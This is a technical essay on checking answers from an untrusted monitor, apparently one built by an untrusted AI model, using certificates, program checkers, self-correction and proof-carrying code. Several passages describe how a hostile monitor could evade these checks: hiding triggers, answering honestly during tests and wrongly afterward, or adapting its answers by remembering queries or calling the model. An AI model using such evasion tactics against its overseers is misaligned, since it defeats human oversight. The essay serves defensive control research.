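The difference between certifying and strongly certifying programs could matter for a tripwire. Suppose a tripwire uses binary search to look for a file called "decoy" in an alphabetical list of opened files. To certify that the name is absent, it can return two neighbouring entries, such as "calendar" and "report", between which "decoy" would have to appear. The checker can confirm this with two look-ups. But if the list is out of order and reads "budget, decoy, calendar, report", the same two neighbours pass the check even though somebody opened the decoy. The program is certifying but not strongly certifying, because its certificate proves only that either the name is absent or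 the list is out of order. If an adversary might be able to disturb the order, the developers also need to check the order, which means reading the whole list.

A program that tries random solutions until one works is of the weakest kind. It can prove that a solution exists but never halts if there is none. Developers who install a monitor like this would have to set a deadline and treat a missing answer as an alarm.

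### Certificates for the flow example

In the flow example, x is the record of data flows and y is "alarm" or "no alarm". A path from P to N certifies an alarm, and the checker only has to confirm that each arrow on the path is in the record. A set S of places can certify "no alarm" if it contains P, does not contain N, and is closed under the recorded flows, meaning that no recorded arrow leads from a place inside S to a place outside it. Such a set rules out any recorded path from P to N, because that path would start inside S and end outside it, so one of its arrows would have to lead out of S.

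The set {P, A, B} works for the original record of four flows. The last row of the table adds the flow from B to C.

| Flow | Starts in {P, A, B}? | Ends in {P, A, B}? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P → A | yes | yes | fine |
| A → B | yes | yes | fine |
| C → B | no | yes | fine |
| C → N | no | no | fine |
| B → C (added) | yes | no | reject |

A dishonest monitor could not get the "no alarm" answer accepted by adding C to the set, because the arrow from C to N would then lead out of the set, and adding N too would break the second condition. No set can work, because the record now contains the path P, A, B, C, N, which the checker will accept as a certificate for "alarm".

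The whole checker fits in a few lines of Python, with the flows stored as a set of pairs:

```
def check(flows, answer, w):
    if answer == "alarm":
        return (len(w) >= 2 and w[0] == "P" and w[-1] == "N"
                and all(step in flows for step in zip(w, w[1:])))
    if answer == "no alarm":
        return ("P" in w and "N" not in w
                and all(y in w for (x, y) in flows if x in w))
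    return False
```

The certificate w has to arrive as plain data, because a Python object can carry its own code. With that precaution, the checker is sound by the argument about leaving S. It is also complete. If there is no path to N, the set of all places that data from P can reach meets the three conditions, so an honest monitor can always supply a valid certificate.

Checking certificates also protects against hidden triggers, which random testing is very unlikely to find. A certifying monitor can contain a trigger, but a false "no alarm" has no valid certificate, so the checker rejects it the first time it occurs, even if nobody has found the trigger. If developers treat every rejected or missing certificate as an alarm, a hostile monitor can waste their time with false alarms, but it cannot hide a path that is in the record.

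### Why "no alarm" is harder to certify

Even in this small example, an alarm is easier to support than "no alarm". Checking an alarm takes four look-ups, however many millions of flows the record contains, while checking "no alarm" requires a pass over all of them. Gaps in the record also affect an alarm less. If the logging software missed some flows, a path made of recorded flows still exists, but an unrecorded flow may lead out of a set that looks closed.

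The gap can be enormous for harder problems. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a checker can test quickly, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. As McConnell and colleagues point out, a problem with such certificates for both answers belongs to both classes. Finding a path in a graph is one example.

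A small change to the flow example makes it much harder. Suppose the only route runs from P through A, B and C to N, and two switches, x and y, control which flows are possible:

1. P → A is open if x is on or y is on.
2. A → B is open if x is on or y is off.
3. B → C is open if x is off or y is on.
4. C → N is open if x is off or y is off.

The monitor must now raise an alarm if any setting of the switches would let data travel from P to N. Each of the four settings closes exactly one step, so the correct answer is "no alarm". With 100 switches there would be about 10^30 settings. An alarm would still be easy to certify, because the monitor could name one setting that opens every step. Nobody knows a kind of certificate for "no alarm" that is always short. When a step can depend on three or more switches, deciding whether some setting opens every step is the Boolean satisfiability problem,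 or SAT, and every problem in NP can be translated into it. If "no alarm" always had a short certificate, NP and coNP would therefore be the same class, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

Programs that solve SAT problems can still certify many negative answers in practice. They treat each of the four conditions above as a clause, a list of options of which at least one must hold, and derive new clauses until they reach the empty clause, which no setting can satisfy. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, uses these same four clauses to explain LRAT, a widely used format for such refutations. Writing 1 for "x is on" and 2 for "y is on", the whole proof is two lines:

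```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first number on each line labels a new clause. The numbers before the first 0 are the clause's options, and those between the zeros are hints, which list the earlier clauses the checker should use, in order. The first line adds clause 5, "x is on". To test it, the checker assumes x is off. Clause 1 then forces y to be on, and clause 2 fails, so x must be on. The second line adds the empty clause. Clause 5 puts x on, clause 3 then forces y to be on, and clause 4 fails, so no setting of the switches opens the whole route.

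Because of the hints, the checker never has to search. An older format, DRAT, leaves them out, so its checkers have to find the right clauses themselves. Bjørner, Heule and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning (Dagstuhl Seminar 25231)*, consider it crucial that such proofs add little to the solver's work and are easy to check. The proofs can still be very long. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a SAT solver to study whether one can colour whole numbers in two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² share a colour. A valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 takes up about a kilobyte, but their proof that none exists up to 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes.

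The same imbalance appears in any claim that nothing better or nothing worse exists. *Guaranteed indirect delivery in directed networks* (2026) looks for the best possible networks for a delivery problem. One example proves that a network can reach a given score, but proving that none does better requires excluding every alternative, including those the search program skipped. Security analyses have this difficulty with their most valuable results. A solver that finds an attack can display it, but as Philipp notes, a bare report that no attack path exists leaves nothing to inspect. A monitor will presumably answer "no alarm" nearly all the time, so developers should ask early what could certify that answer.

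### Could every program supply certificates?

In theory, almost every program could prove that each of its answers is right. McConnell and colleagues proved that any deterministic program that accepts all inputs has a strongly certifying version that needs at most a constant factor more time and working memory. The theorem assumes that somebody has a proof, in a formal system, that the program halts on every input and always answers correctly. The certificate consists of the program's text, that proof, and a record of the program's run on the given input. The checker tests the proof and replays the run.

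The result is weaker when the task has a non-trivial precondition. Suppose a program must report what another program s outputs on an input x, given a promise that s halts on x. It can do this by running s. But a certifying version would have to halt even when the promise is false, which would require solving the halting problem, so no certifying program exists for this task. A weakly certifying version always exists, again assuming a formal proof that the original program is correct whenever the precondition holds.

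Mehlhorn (2014), in slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, wrote that he still believed the opposite should be true, but that he could prove the theorem for every formalisation he tried. His discomfort seems reasonable, because the construction assumes a correctness proof, and all the difficulty lies in producing that proof. Developers who had such a proof for a monitor could check it once and would hardly need a certificate for each answer. Replaying the run also takes about as much computation as the original run. The theorem is mainly useful as encouragement to look for natural certificates, such as the closed set, which require no proof about the monitor.

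### Proving the checkers correct

A certificate can be trusted only as far as the program that checks it. The proof in the mathematics paper *Tuza's conjecture for graphs of maximum degree at most seven* (2026) relies on a catalogue of certificates, and its software was developed with extensive help from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The paper holds that only the certificates matter, and a separate program re-verifies them without reference to how they were produced. That is the right way to treat output from an untrusted source. But the AI tools also helped with the computational checks, so a sceptical reader would want to inspect the checking program or write another.

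Until 2011, when people asked Mehlhorn how he knew that LEDA's checkers were correct, he answered that they were so simple. One of them turned out to be wrong. It belonged to the module for maximum matchings. A matching is a set of edges of which no two share a node, like a list of pairs in which nobody appears twice, and the module looks for the largest one. As a certificate, it labels the nodes so that every edge either touches a node labelled 1 or joins two nodes with the same label of 2 or more. If n₁ nodes have label 1, n₂ have label 2 and so on, no matching can have more edges than

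n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Each node labelled 1 can belong to only one pair, and the nodes with any other label can only pair up among themselves. In a triangle, for example, labelling all three nodes 2 gives a limit of ⌊3/2⌋ = 1 pair. If the matching has exactly as many edges as the limit allows, it must be a largest one.

Experts wrote and published the matching checker as an example of code too simple to get wrong. It had only 26 lines, compared with 280 for the module. While trying to verify it, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, found that it never tested whether the edges of the matching belonged to the graph. An earlier article by the same group, *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011), describes the missing test as whether the edges form a matching.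 The code that Abdulaziz and colleagues reprinted contains neither test, so it would accept one edge listed five times, as long as the labels were valid and gave a limit of five.

Mehlhorn and a colleague tried to verify checkers formally around 2000 and failed, but he and several others succeeded between 2011 and 2014. They had to prove first that each checker always halts and accepts exactly the certificates that satisfy W, and second that W implies a correct answer. They used VCC, a tool that verifies C programs, for the first proof and Isabelle for the second. Isabelle is a proof assistant, which is software for writing formal proofs that a small kernel checks step by step. Their checkers for connectivity, shortest paths and matchings had 61, 107 and 124 lines of C, and each line needed 6.7 lines of annotation and proof on average.

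The shortest-path checker comes closest to what the flow example needs. It takes a claimed distance from the start for every node, with infinity for nodes that no path reaches. One condition it checks is that, for every edge from u to v, the distance of v is at most the distance of u plus the length of the edge. An edge from a node at a finite distance to one at an infinite distance would violate this condition, so the nodes at finite distances form a closed set, like {P, A, B}. In *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, Rizkallah later verified a version of this checker entirely within Isabelle, in about 450 lines including the program.

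In *Verification of Certifying Computations through AutoCorres and Simpl*, Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn also worked entirely within Isabelle, so they no longer had to trust VCC. They verified LEDA's checker for non-planar graphs, which took about 300 lines of C and 3,200 lines of proof. They also found a weakness in the connectivity checker that the group had already verified. The checker stored certain distances in a number type that was too small, so some connected graphs had no certificate that fitted. It was still sound, but it was incomplete in a way the first proof had not revealed.

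These proofs cover the researchers' hand translations of LEDA's checkers, not the original C++ programs. A LEDA user therefore still relies on the translations being equivalent to the originals. Developers writing a new checker can avoid this gap by using a language that supports verification and running the same code they verify.

The group also considered verifying LEDA's matching algorithm itself, but estimated that its 330 lines would take several person-years. Since then, Abdulaziz, Ammer and colleagues (2026) have published *IsaGraphLib*, about 300,000 lines of Isabelle covering more than 30 complete graph algorithms, including the standard method for maximum matchings. Language models wrote parts of the library. Verifying a whole algorithm is now a realistic alternative to certifying its answers, at least for well-understood problems like these.

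### What an accepted certificate covers

An accepted certificate shows only that one answer is right, so developers have to run the checker on every answer they rely on. They still need a safety policy, because a certificate doesn't restrict what else the monitor does.

The certificate also applies only to the input that the checker read. McConnell and colleagues warn that a program could tamper with its input. In their example of sorting, it isn't enough to check that the output list is in order, because the program may have dropped some items. Similarly, if the monitor gives the checker its own copy of the flow record, it can leave out the arrow from B to C, and the set {P, A, B} will pass. The checker has to get the record from the original source. Even then, other software must turn the stored file into arrows. Philipp therefore limits his guarantee to the input "as read by the trusted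 parser". If that software skips a line or confuses two file names, the checker will correctly verify an answer about the wrong graph.

Certificates save work only if checking an answer is easier than finding it. In the original flow example, checking is no easier, because the checker reads every arrow once to confirm "no alarm", and a simple search from P follows each arrow at most once. Developers could write that search themselves, or take a verified one, and ignore the untrusted monitor. Checking is easier in the version with 100 switches, where a powerful solver may take a long time to find a refutation but each step is simple to check. For some other problems, the known ways to produce certificates are too slow. Programs can decide whether a network stays connected after the loss of any two nodes in time proportional to the network's size, but the best certifying methods that McConnell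 and his co-authors knew of in 2010 took time proportional to the square of the number of nodes.

If a tool answers only "alarm" or "no alarm", without a certificate, checking its answer can't be faster than running the fastest possible monitor. A checker that could tell whether "no alarm" was right for any record would itself be a complete monitor, because developers could submit "no alarm" every time and read the true answer from the checker's verdict. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's checkers, which need no certificate, get around this by also running the untrusted program on other inputs.

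## Can answers be checked when no certificate is supplied?

A verifier who receives only "alarm" or "no alarm" can still question the program further. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, built a theory on this idea. Their program checker is a randomised program that judges one answer of a suspect program Q. It may run Q on the input x and on any other inputs it chooses, but it doesn't need to see Q's code. It has to meet two conditions:

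1. If Q is correct on every input, the checker accepts Q's answer on x with high probability.
2. If Q's answer on x is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability.

*Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) gives Blum's original version, in which the user picks a number k and each condition may fail with probability at most 1/2^k, or about one in a million when k = 20. If the program is right on x but wrong on some other input, neither condition applies, and the checker may accept or reject. A rejection is still useful because the program does have a bug.

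The flow example has a simple checker of this kind. Suppose the monitor returns "no alarm" for the record of four flows and supplies no certificate. The checker can submit copies of the record in which A, B or C has swapped names with N. A correct monitor returns "alarm" for A and B, which data from P can reach, and "no alarm" for C. The checker can then confirm that no arrow leads out of the set {P, A, B}, which serves as the missing certificate. If the monitor instead returns "alarm" for the original record, the checker can delete arrows one at a time, restoring any whose removal changes the answer to "no alarm". If the monitor is correct, the remaining arrows form a path from P to N, which certifies the alarm.

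### Why a checker has to be fast

Like the certificate checker for this example, though, this one does at least as much work as a plain search for a path.

Kompella and Adleman note that every task a computer can do has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program for the task and compares answers. But developers who had a correct program wouldn't need Q. A second program written for checking may contain the same mistake as Q, as the notes *Testing Correcting* warn and as the experiments with N-version programming showed.

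Blum and Kannan therefore added a rule about speed. Leaving aside the time Q spends answering, the ratio of the checker's running time to that of any program for the task must shrink towards zero as inputs get larger. For most tasks nobody knows the fastest possible program, so in practice researchers compare the checker with the fastest known one. Ergun, Kannan and Kumar explain in *Spot-Checkers* that this helps because a checker that is faster than every correct program can't itself be one of those programs. It doesn't have time to solve the problem, so it has to test the answer in some other way.

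A program that uses a different method can still have its own bug, as LEDA's matching checker did, but the same mistake is less likely to appear in both programs. The rule also doesn't count the computation used by calls to Q, so Magniez, Rerra and Boutara, in *Du calcul probabiliste au calcul quantique* (2012), also want the number of calls to be small.

### Freivalds' test for matrix products

Rūsiņš Freivalds found one of the neatest examples in the 1970s. Suppose a program claims that the product of two tables of numbers, U and V, is W:

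```
U = 1  2      V = 2  0      W =  4   6
    3  4          1  3          10  13
```

The last entry of W is wrong, because 3 × 0 + 4 × 3 is 12. To test W without multiplying U by V, the checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones. It multiplies V by r, multiplies U by the result, and compares this with W times r. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | U(Vr) | Wr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
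| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | reject |

Half of the choices expose the error here, and at least half do for tables of any size. Suppose W has an error in column j. Changing the jth entry of r from 0 to 1, with the other entries fixed, changes the difference between the two results by the size of that error, so at most one of the two values can make the results match. A correct W always passes, while a wrong W passes one round with probability at most 1/2 and k independent rounds with probability at most 2^−k.

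Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications by the usual method, while one round of the test takes about three million steps and doesn't have to call the program again. Twenty rounds take about 60 million steps and miss a wrong product less than once in a million times.

### A checker for graph isomorphism

Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one can turn it into the other. When Blum and Kannan wrote, nobody knew of a fast program that could decide this for all graphs, but they had a fast checker for the problem. The checker's procedure depends on Q's answer.

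If Q answers that the graphs G1 and G2 are isomorphic, the checker uses Q to find the renaming:

1. It attaches a distinctive marker, such as a large cluster of extra nodes, to one node of G1.
2. It attaches the same marker to each node of G2 in turn and asks Q whether the marked graphs are isomorphic.
3. When Q says yes, the checker pairs the two marked nodes and moves on to another node of G1 with a new kind of marker.
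4. Once every node has a partner, the checker compares the original graphs edge by edge. It rejects Q's answer if any edge fails to match, or if Q found no partner for some node.

If Q answers that the graphs are not isomorphic, there is no renaming to find, so the checker sets Q a puzzle:

1. It tosses a coin to choose G1 or G2 and keeps the result secret.
2. It renames the nodes of the chosen graph at random.
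3. It shows Q the shuffled graph and asks whether it is isomorphic to G1.
4. It rejects if Q says yes when the coin chose G2, or no when the coin chose G1.

If the graphs differ, a correct program gives the right reply every time. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of G1 looks exactly like a shuffled copy of G2, so the question contains no information about the coin. Any reply from Q then matches the coin with probability 1/2, and Q passes k rounds with probability 2^−k. The checker thus gets good evidence for a negative answer, the kind that was hard to certify in the previous section, without a certificate.

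### Correcting a program with its own answers

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld went further and used a program's answers to repair its mistakes. Their method suits functions with a simple algebraic rule. Take a checksum that looks at certain positions in a string of bits and outputs 1 if they contain an odd number of ones. Write x ⊕ y for the string that has a 1 wherever x and y differ. The checksum f then satisfies

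f(x) ⊕ f(y) = f(x ⊕ y)

for all x and y. A function with this property is linear. To self-test a program Q that should compute f, the developers choose x and y at random many times and check whether Q(x) ⊕ Q(y) = Q(x ⊕ y). They don't need to know any of the right answers. If Q almost always passes, it agrees with some linear function on almost all inputs. That function may be the wrong one, since a program that always answers 0 passes every time, so the developers also have to confirm separately that it is the function they want.

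Self-correction then deals with the inputs on which Q is still wrong. To find f(x), the developers pick a random string r and compute Q(x ⊕ r) ⊕ Q(r). Suppose Q should compute whether a three-bit string has an odd number of ones, and its only mistake is to return 1 for 101. To correct that mistake with r = 011, the developers run Q on 110 and 011. Q correctly returns 0 for both, and 0 ⊕ 0 = 0 is the right answer for 101. The method works for six of the eight choices of r and fails only if r is 000 or 101, because one of the two inputs is then 101 itself.

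With 64-bit strings and one hidden trigger, the chance of picking an unlucky r is 2 in 2^64, so self-correction makes the trigger harmless without anyone having to find it.

The method also tolerates more errors than that. Suppose Q fails the linearity test on a fraction ε ≤ 1% of random pairs. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for every x, at least a fraction 1 − 4ε of the choices of r give the same corrected value, apart from small estimation errors. At ε = 1% that is about 96%, so a majority vote over a few dozen choices of r is very reliable.

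Kompella and Adleman used a similar rule to check modular exponentiation, which underlies RSA encryption. The task is to find the remainder when a^b is divided by m. Suppose a program returns 4 as the remainder when 3^5 is divided by 7, though the correct remainder is 5. The checker picks another exponent at random, say 2, and runs the program on 3^2 and 3^7. The program correctly returns 2 and 3. Since 3^5 × 3^2 = 3^7, the product of the first two remainders should also leave remainder 3. But 4 × 2 = 8 leaves remainder 1, so at least one answer is wrong. The check works only if the program is right on most exponents, so the checker tests small exponents directly and then uses those results to test larger ones.

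The number of multiplications the checker needs grows with the logarithm of the number of digits in b, while the fastest method that Kompella and Adleman knew needed a number proportional to the number of digits. The checker therefore meets the speed rule, but that rule concerns growth, so a checker can meet it and still be slower than direct calculation at practical sizes. By a rough count of the steps in their algorithm, checking a result for an exponent of 2,048 binary digits to an error of one in a thousand would take several times as many multiplications as calculating it directly.

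### Which problems have checkers?

A checker questioning a program resembles an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. As Mahmoody and Xiao explain in *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT* (2009), Blum and Kannan showed that a yes-or-no problem has a checker exactly when both its "yes" and its "no" answers have interactive proofs of a restricted kind. In these proofs, the prover only has to answer further instances of the same problem, and the proof only has to withstand a prover whose answers are fixed in advance.

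Results about interactive proofs therefore produced checkers for some extremely hard problems. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015) gives as examples the hardest problems in three classes: problems that reduce to counting solutions, those that need only a moderate amount of memory, and those that take exponential time.

Nobody seems to know whether SAT has a checker, even though it is easier than these problems. SAT is the problem underlying the flow example with switches, and either all NP-complete problems have checkers or none do. A "yes" is easy to check. If a program answers that some setting of the switches opens the whole route, the checker can fix the first switch to "on", ask again, try "off" if the answer is no, and continue through the other switches until it has a complete setting to test. For a "no", the known interactive proofs require the prover to count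 the settings that satisfy various conditions. A program for counting solutions can do that, but a program for SAT can only determine whether the count is zero.

In a November 2010 revision, Mahmoody and Xiao wrote that whether SAT has a checker had been an open question for twenty years, with no consensus on the answer. They also showed that SAT would have a checker if a certain kind of argument could base one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on the difficulty of NP-complete problems. Cryptographers have wanted such a result for decades, so a checker for SAT may be hard to find, but the idea is not absurd.

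Any claim that a problem is still open should now be dated, because OpenAI published many solutions in autumn 2026. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) discusses some of them. No answer to the question of whether SAT has a checker appears to have been published. The checker is usually required only to run in polynomial time, as defined in *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (Williams, 2011). If P = NP, a checker could solve SAT itself in that time, so a proof that SAT has no checker would also prove that P and NP differ. *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (GeekRadar, 2026) still described P versus NP as open on November 29, so no such proof was known then.

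Developers have some alternatives for problems without a known checker. Micali, in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, shows that programs for NP-complete problems are checkable in a cryptographic sense, provided his proofs can be implemented in a particular way. In the 2015 paper on honest oracles, a verifier has several programs, at least one of which is correct. If they all give the same answer, it must be right. Otherwise, a procedure called a selector questions them to find the right answer. Selectors exist for some problems that probably have no checker. However, a developer whose programs all came from one untrusted model can't assume that any of them is correct.

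### The program must be fixed before the questions

All these definitions assume that Q is a function: it gives the same answer to the same input whatever the checker asked before, and nobody can alter it after the checker has drawn its random bits. Mahmoody and Xiao call this a "static, fixed" prover and describe it as severely restricted. The assumption suits a program with an ordinary bug. It can fail for a monitor that keeps a memory between calls, and it fails badly for one that consults the untrusted model while it runs, because the model can then see the questions and adjust its answers. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1989) devoted a separate paper to this problem, *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings*.

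Self-correction depends heavily on this assumption. Each of the questions x ⊕ r and r is a random string, so a program without memory can't detect that the developers are asking about x. A program that stores both questions can combine them to recover x, and then answer one of them wrongly. It could also answer correctly throughout the self-test and wrongly afterwards.

Freivalds' test and the isomorphism checker are more robust. In Freivalds' test, the program outputs W before the checker draws r, so memory can't help it. In the isomorphism checker, the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin flip, however much the program has stored. But both fail if the random bits leak. For example, if the program could tell in advance that r would be (1, 0), it could put any error in the second column of W without being caught.

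*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, November 2026) describes how a verifier can check a SAT solver's refutation by questioning two provers, without reading the refutation itself. The refutation can be exponentially longer than the formula, but the verifier's work grows only in proportion to the formula's length. On formulas with up to 250 variables, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional proof checker, while the provers needed about 150 times as long as an ordinary solver. The protocol could spare a verifier from reading proofs that take up 200 terabytes, but it is reliable only if the two provers exchange no information, or if a single prover answers some questions as if it had no memory. The verifier can't check whether either condition holds. Czerner and colleagues conclude that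 such protocols offer safety but are unsuitable where security is needed.

That verifier sees only the provers' messages. Developers who run a monitor on their own machines can do more, because they can enforce the assumption from outside:

- Freezing the code means checking and running one exact file, with no updates and no network connection. The monitor then can't consult the untrusted model.
- Resetting the state means starting every call from the same clean copy, with no access to earlier files or to the clock. Each answer then depends only on the input.
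- Keeping the random bits secret means drawing them after the code is frozen, from a source that neither the program nor its author can read or predict. Otherwise the author could have prepared the program for exactly those questions.

Together these steps turn the monitor back into the fixed program that the theorems describe, although developers must also trust the software that isolates it. If a monitor needs to remember earlier events, developers can store the history themselves and include it in each input. If it has to call the untrusted model, they can't freeze it in this way and should rely only on checks that work against a program with memory.

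### Few monitoring tasks have the right structure

These methods apply to some parts of a monitoring system. Log files often carry checksums, and many simple checksums are linear. Checking an RSA signature on a log involves modular exponentiation. Totals, such as the amount of data sent to each address, follow simple rules of addition. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and a later section considers whether self-correction can help there.

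Even finding a path can be done with algebra, by writing the flow record as a table with a 1 for each flow and a 1 for each place paired with itself. Squaring this table twice counts the routes of up to four steps, and no path between five places needs more than four. If the monitor supplies both squared tables, Freivalds' test can check them. But this is no less work for the checker than a plain search, because a table for n places has n² entries and there are at most about n² flows to search.

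The decisions that matter most usually lack the structure that self-correction needs. For example, if a log is split in two, a tripwire that looks for the opening of a decoy file should raise an alarm on the whole log exactly when it raises one on at least one part. Developers can and should use this rule to catch some faults. But it doesn't allow self-correction, because splitting the log or mixing it with harmless entries leaves a hidden trigger in place, whereas x ⊕ r hides x completely. A monitor that judges whether an AI agent misled its user has no such rule to test.

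Without such a rule, checking the program by questioning it from outside can be infeasible. Williams considers a black box that takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1, and asks whether it ever outputs 1. An adversary can answer 0 to every question until the last, so the verifier may need all 2^n questions. This argument applies only to a verifier who can't look inside the box, and developers who receive a monitor normally also receive its code.

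## Can code arrive with a proof that it is safe to run?

Besides querying a monitor from outside, developers who have its code can refuse to run it unless it comes with a proof that it is safe. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, built a system on this idea and called it proof-carrying code. They wanted to let applications install small programs in an operating system's kernel, the central part that controls memory and devices (unrelated to the proof kernel of a proof assistant). A faulty program there can damage everything else on the machine, so the kernel's designers can't rely on the author's assurance that it is safe.

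The method has five steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy.
2. The producer runs a condition generator, a program that turns the code into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy on every run.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the code.
4. The receiver runs the generator again on the code that arrived, and checks that the proof establishes exactly the resulting formula.
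5. If the check succeeds, the receiver runs the code at full speed, as often as needed, with no further checks.

The policy consists of the generator, the logical rules that a proof may use, and a precondition, which lists what the receiver guarantees when the program starts. The policy can also include a postcondition, which must hold when the program ends. The producer has to find the proof, which can be very hard. Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages of C.

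### The condition for three instructions

In Necula and Lee's main example, the kernel keeps a table whose entries consist of a tag and a data word. A user's program receives the address of one entry in register r0, a storage slot in the processor. It may read both words, but it may write to the data word, which is 8 bytes after the tag, only if the tag isn't zero. This simplified program tries to store the contents of r1 there:

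```
1. r2 := memory[r0]          (read the tag)
2. if r2 = 0, go to the end
3. memory[r0 + 8] := r1      (write the data word)
```

The generator works backwards from the end of the program. At each point, it computes what must be true for the code after that point to run safely.

| Point in the program | What must be true there |
|---|---|
| End | nothing |
| Before 3 | r0 + 8 is writable |
| Before 2 | if r2 ≠ 0, then r0 + 8 is writable |
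| Before 1 | r0 is readable, and if memory[r0] ≠ 0, then r0 + 8 is writable |

In the last row, the generator has replaced r2 with memory[r0], because instruction 1 copies that value into r2. The producer must prove that the last row follows from the precondition, whatever the registers and memory contain. The precondition is that r0 and r0 + 8 are readable, and that r0 + 8 is writable if memory[r0] ≠ 0. It contains both parts of the last row, so the proof is very short. Necula and Lee's version reaches the tag by adding 8 to the address and then subtracting 8, so its proof also needs a rule of 64-bit arithmetic.

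Necula and Lee justified the method with a theorem about an imaginary processor that checks every read and write and stops if one is forbidden. If a program's formula has a valid proof and the precondition holds at the start, the program never attempts a forbidden read or write. A real processor can therefore run the program without these checks, because the proof shows that they would all succeed.

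### Why tampering doesn't help

Suppose somebody deletes instruction 2, so that the program always writes. The condition before instruction 1 becomes "r0 is readable and r0 + 8 is writable". The precondition allows the tag to be zero, so neither the old proof nor any new one can establish this condition, and the receiver rejects the program.

If somebody changes instruction 3 to store r2 instead of r1, the formula stays the same, because the policy restricts where the program writes, not what it writes. The old proof still passes, and the altered program still obeys the policy, although it now does something its author didn't intend.

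The same reasoning covers every other change. An altered proof is invalid, proves some other formula, or still proves the right one. Someone who replaces both code and proof with a matching pair has supplied another safe program. These guarantees hold only if the receiver computes the formula from the code it will run. A digital signature gives a much weaker assurance, because people can sign unsafe programs as easily as safe ones. It shows only who sent the code, which is no reassurance if the sender is an untrusted model.

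### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, which are small programs that examine each message arriving from a network and decide whether an application should receive it. Their policy let a filter read the message and a 16-byte working area, and write only to the working area. All jumps had to go forward, so every filter was sure to finish. They wrote four filters by hand in the machine language of the DEC Alpha processor.

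| Messages accepted | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) messages | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP messages from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP messages between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP messages to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they called "a toy", usually found a proof in five to ten seconds, though a person occasionally had to add a fact about arithmetic to it.

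They compared the filters with three alternatives on a recording of 200,000 messages. The Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), then the standard method, interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs, and was about ten times slower. Software fault isolation inserts checks into the machine code, and the proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters protected this way. They were also faster than filters written in Modula-3, a language with built-in safety checks. For the last filter in the table, the running time saved exceeded the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 messages compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. Their network carried about 1,000 messages a second, so even 28,000 messages took only about half a minute.

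The programs were tiny and had no loops, but the result still matters for monitors because they also read a stream of data and return a short answer. Checking a proof of memory safety was quick in 1996, and today it should take much less time than running the monitor on a day's records.

### Who writes the proofs?

Loops make proofs harder because the generator can't work backwards through an unknown number of repetitions. The producer has to supply a loop invariant, a fact that is true at the start of every repetition. A loop that reads a list of n entries might have the invariant "the position i is between 0 and n". The proof must show that the invariant holds when the loop starts, that each repetition preserves it, and that, given the invariant, every memory access is safe. Necula and Lee wrote a 39-instruction checksum program that contained a loop and ran twice as fast as the version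 in the kernel they used. Its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the invariant by hand, and they considered this the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

*Proof-Carrying Code* applies the method to a hand-written program that adds up the numbers in a list. The invariant only has to describe types, namely that one register holds a list and another holds a whole number. A compiler for a type-safe language already has this kind of information, so it can generate the invariants and the proof itself, which makes it a certifying compiler. Necula and Lee had tried the idea on a small language by 1996. If a compiler bug makes the output unsafe, the proof fails and the receiver rejects the program, so the compiler doesn't have to be in the trusted base.

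Translation validation, which Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed in 1998, treats compilers in a similar way. After each run, a separate validator tries to prove that the output program behaves like the input program. Suppose a compiler simplifies "multiply x by 2, then divide by 2" to x. That is correct in ordinary arithmetic but not for 8-bit numbers that start again from 0 after 255. If x is 200, doubling it gives 400 − 256 = 144, and halving that gives 72 instead of 200. A validator can use a solver to search for an input, such as 200, on which the two programs differ. Like a certificate for one answer, a successful validation covers only one translation. A validator can also fail to prove that a correct translation is correct. Some validators check loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so passing their checks isn't a full proof.

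Translation validation could be useful when an untrusted model speeds up existing code. If developers have a slow monitor they trust, they can ask the model for a faster one and try to prove that the two always agree.

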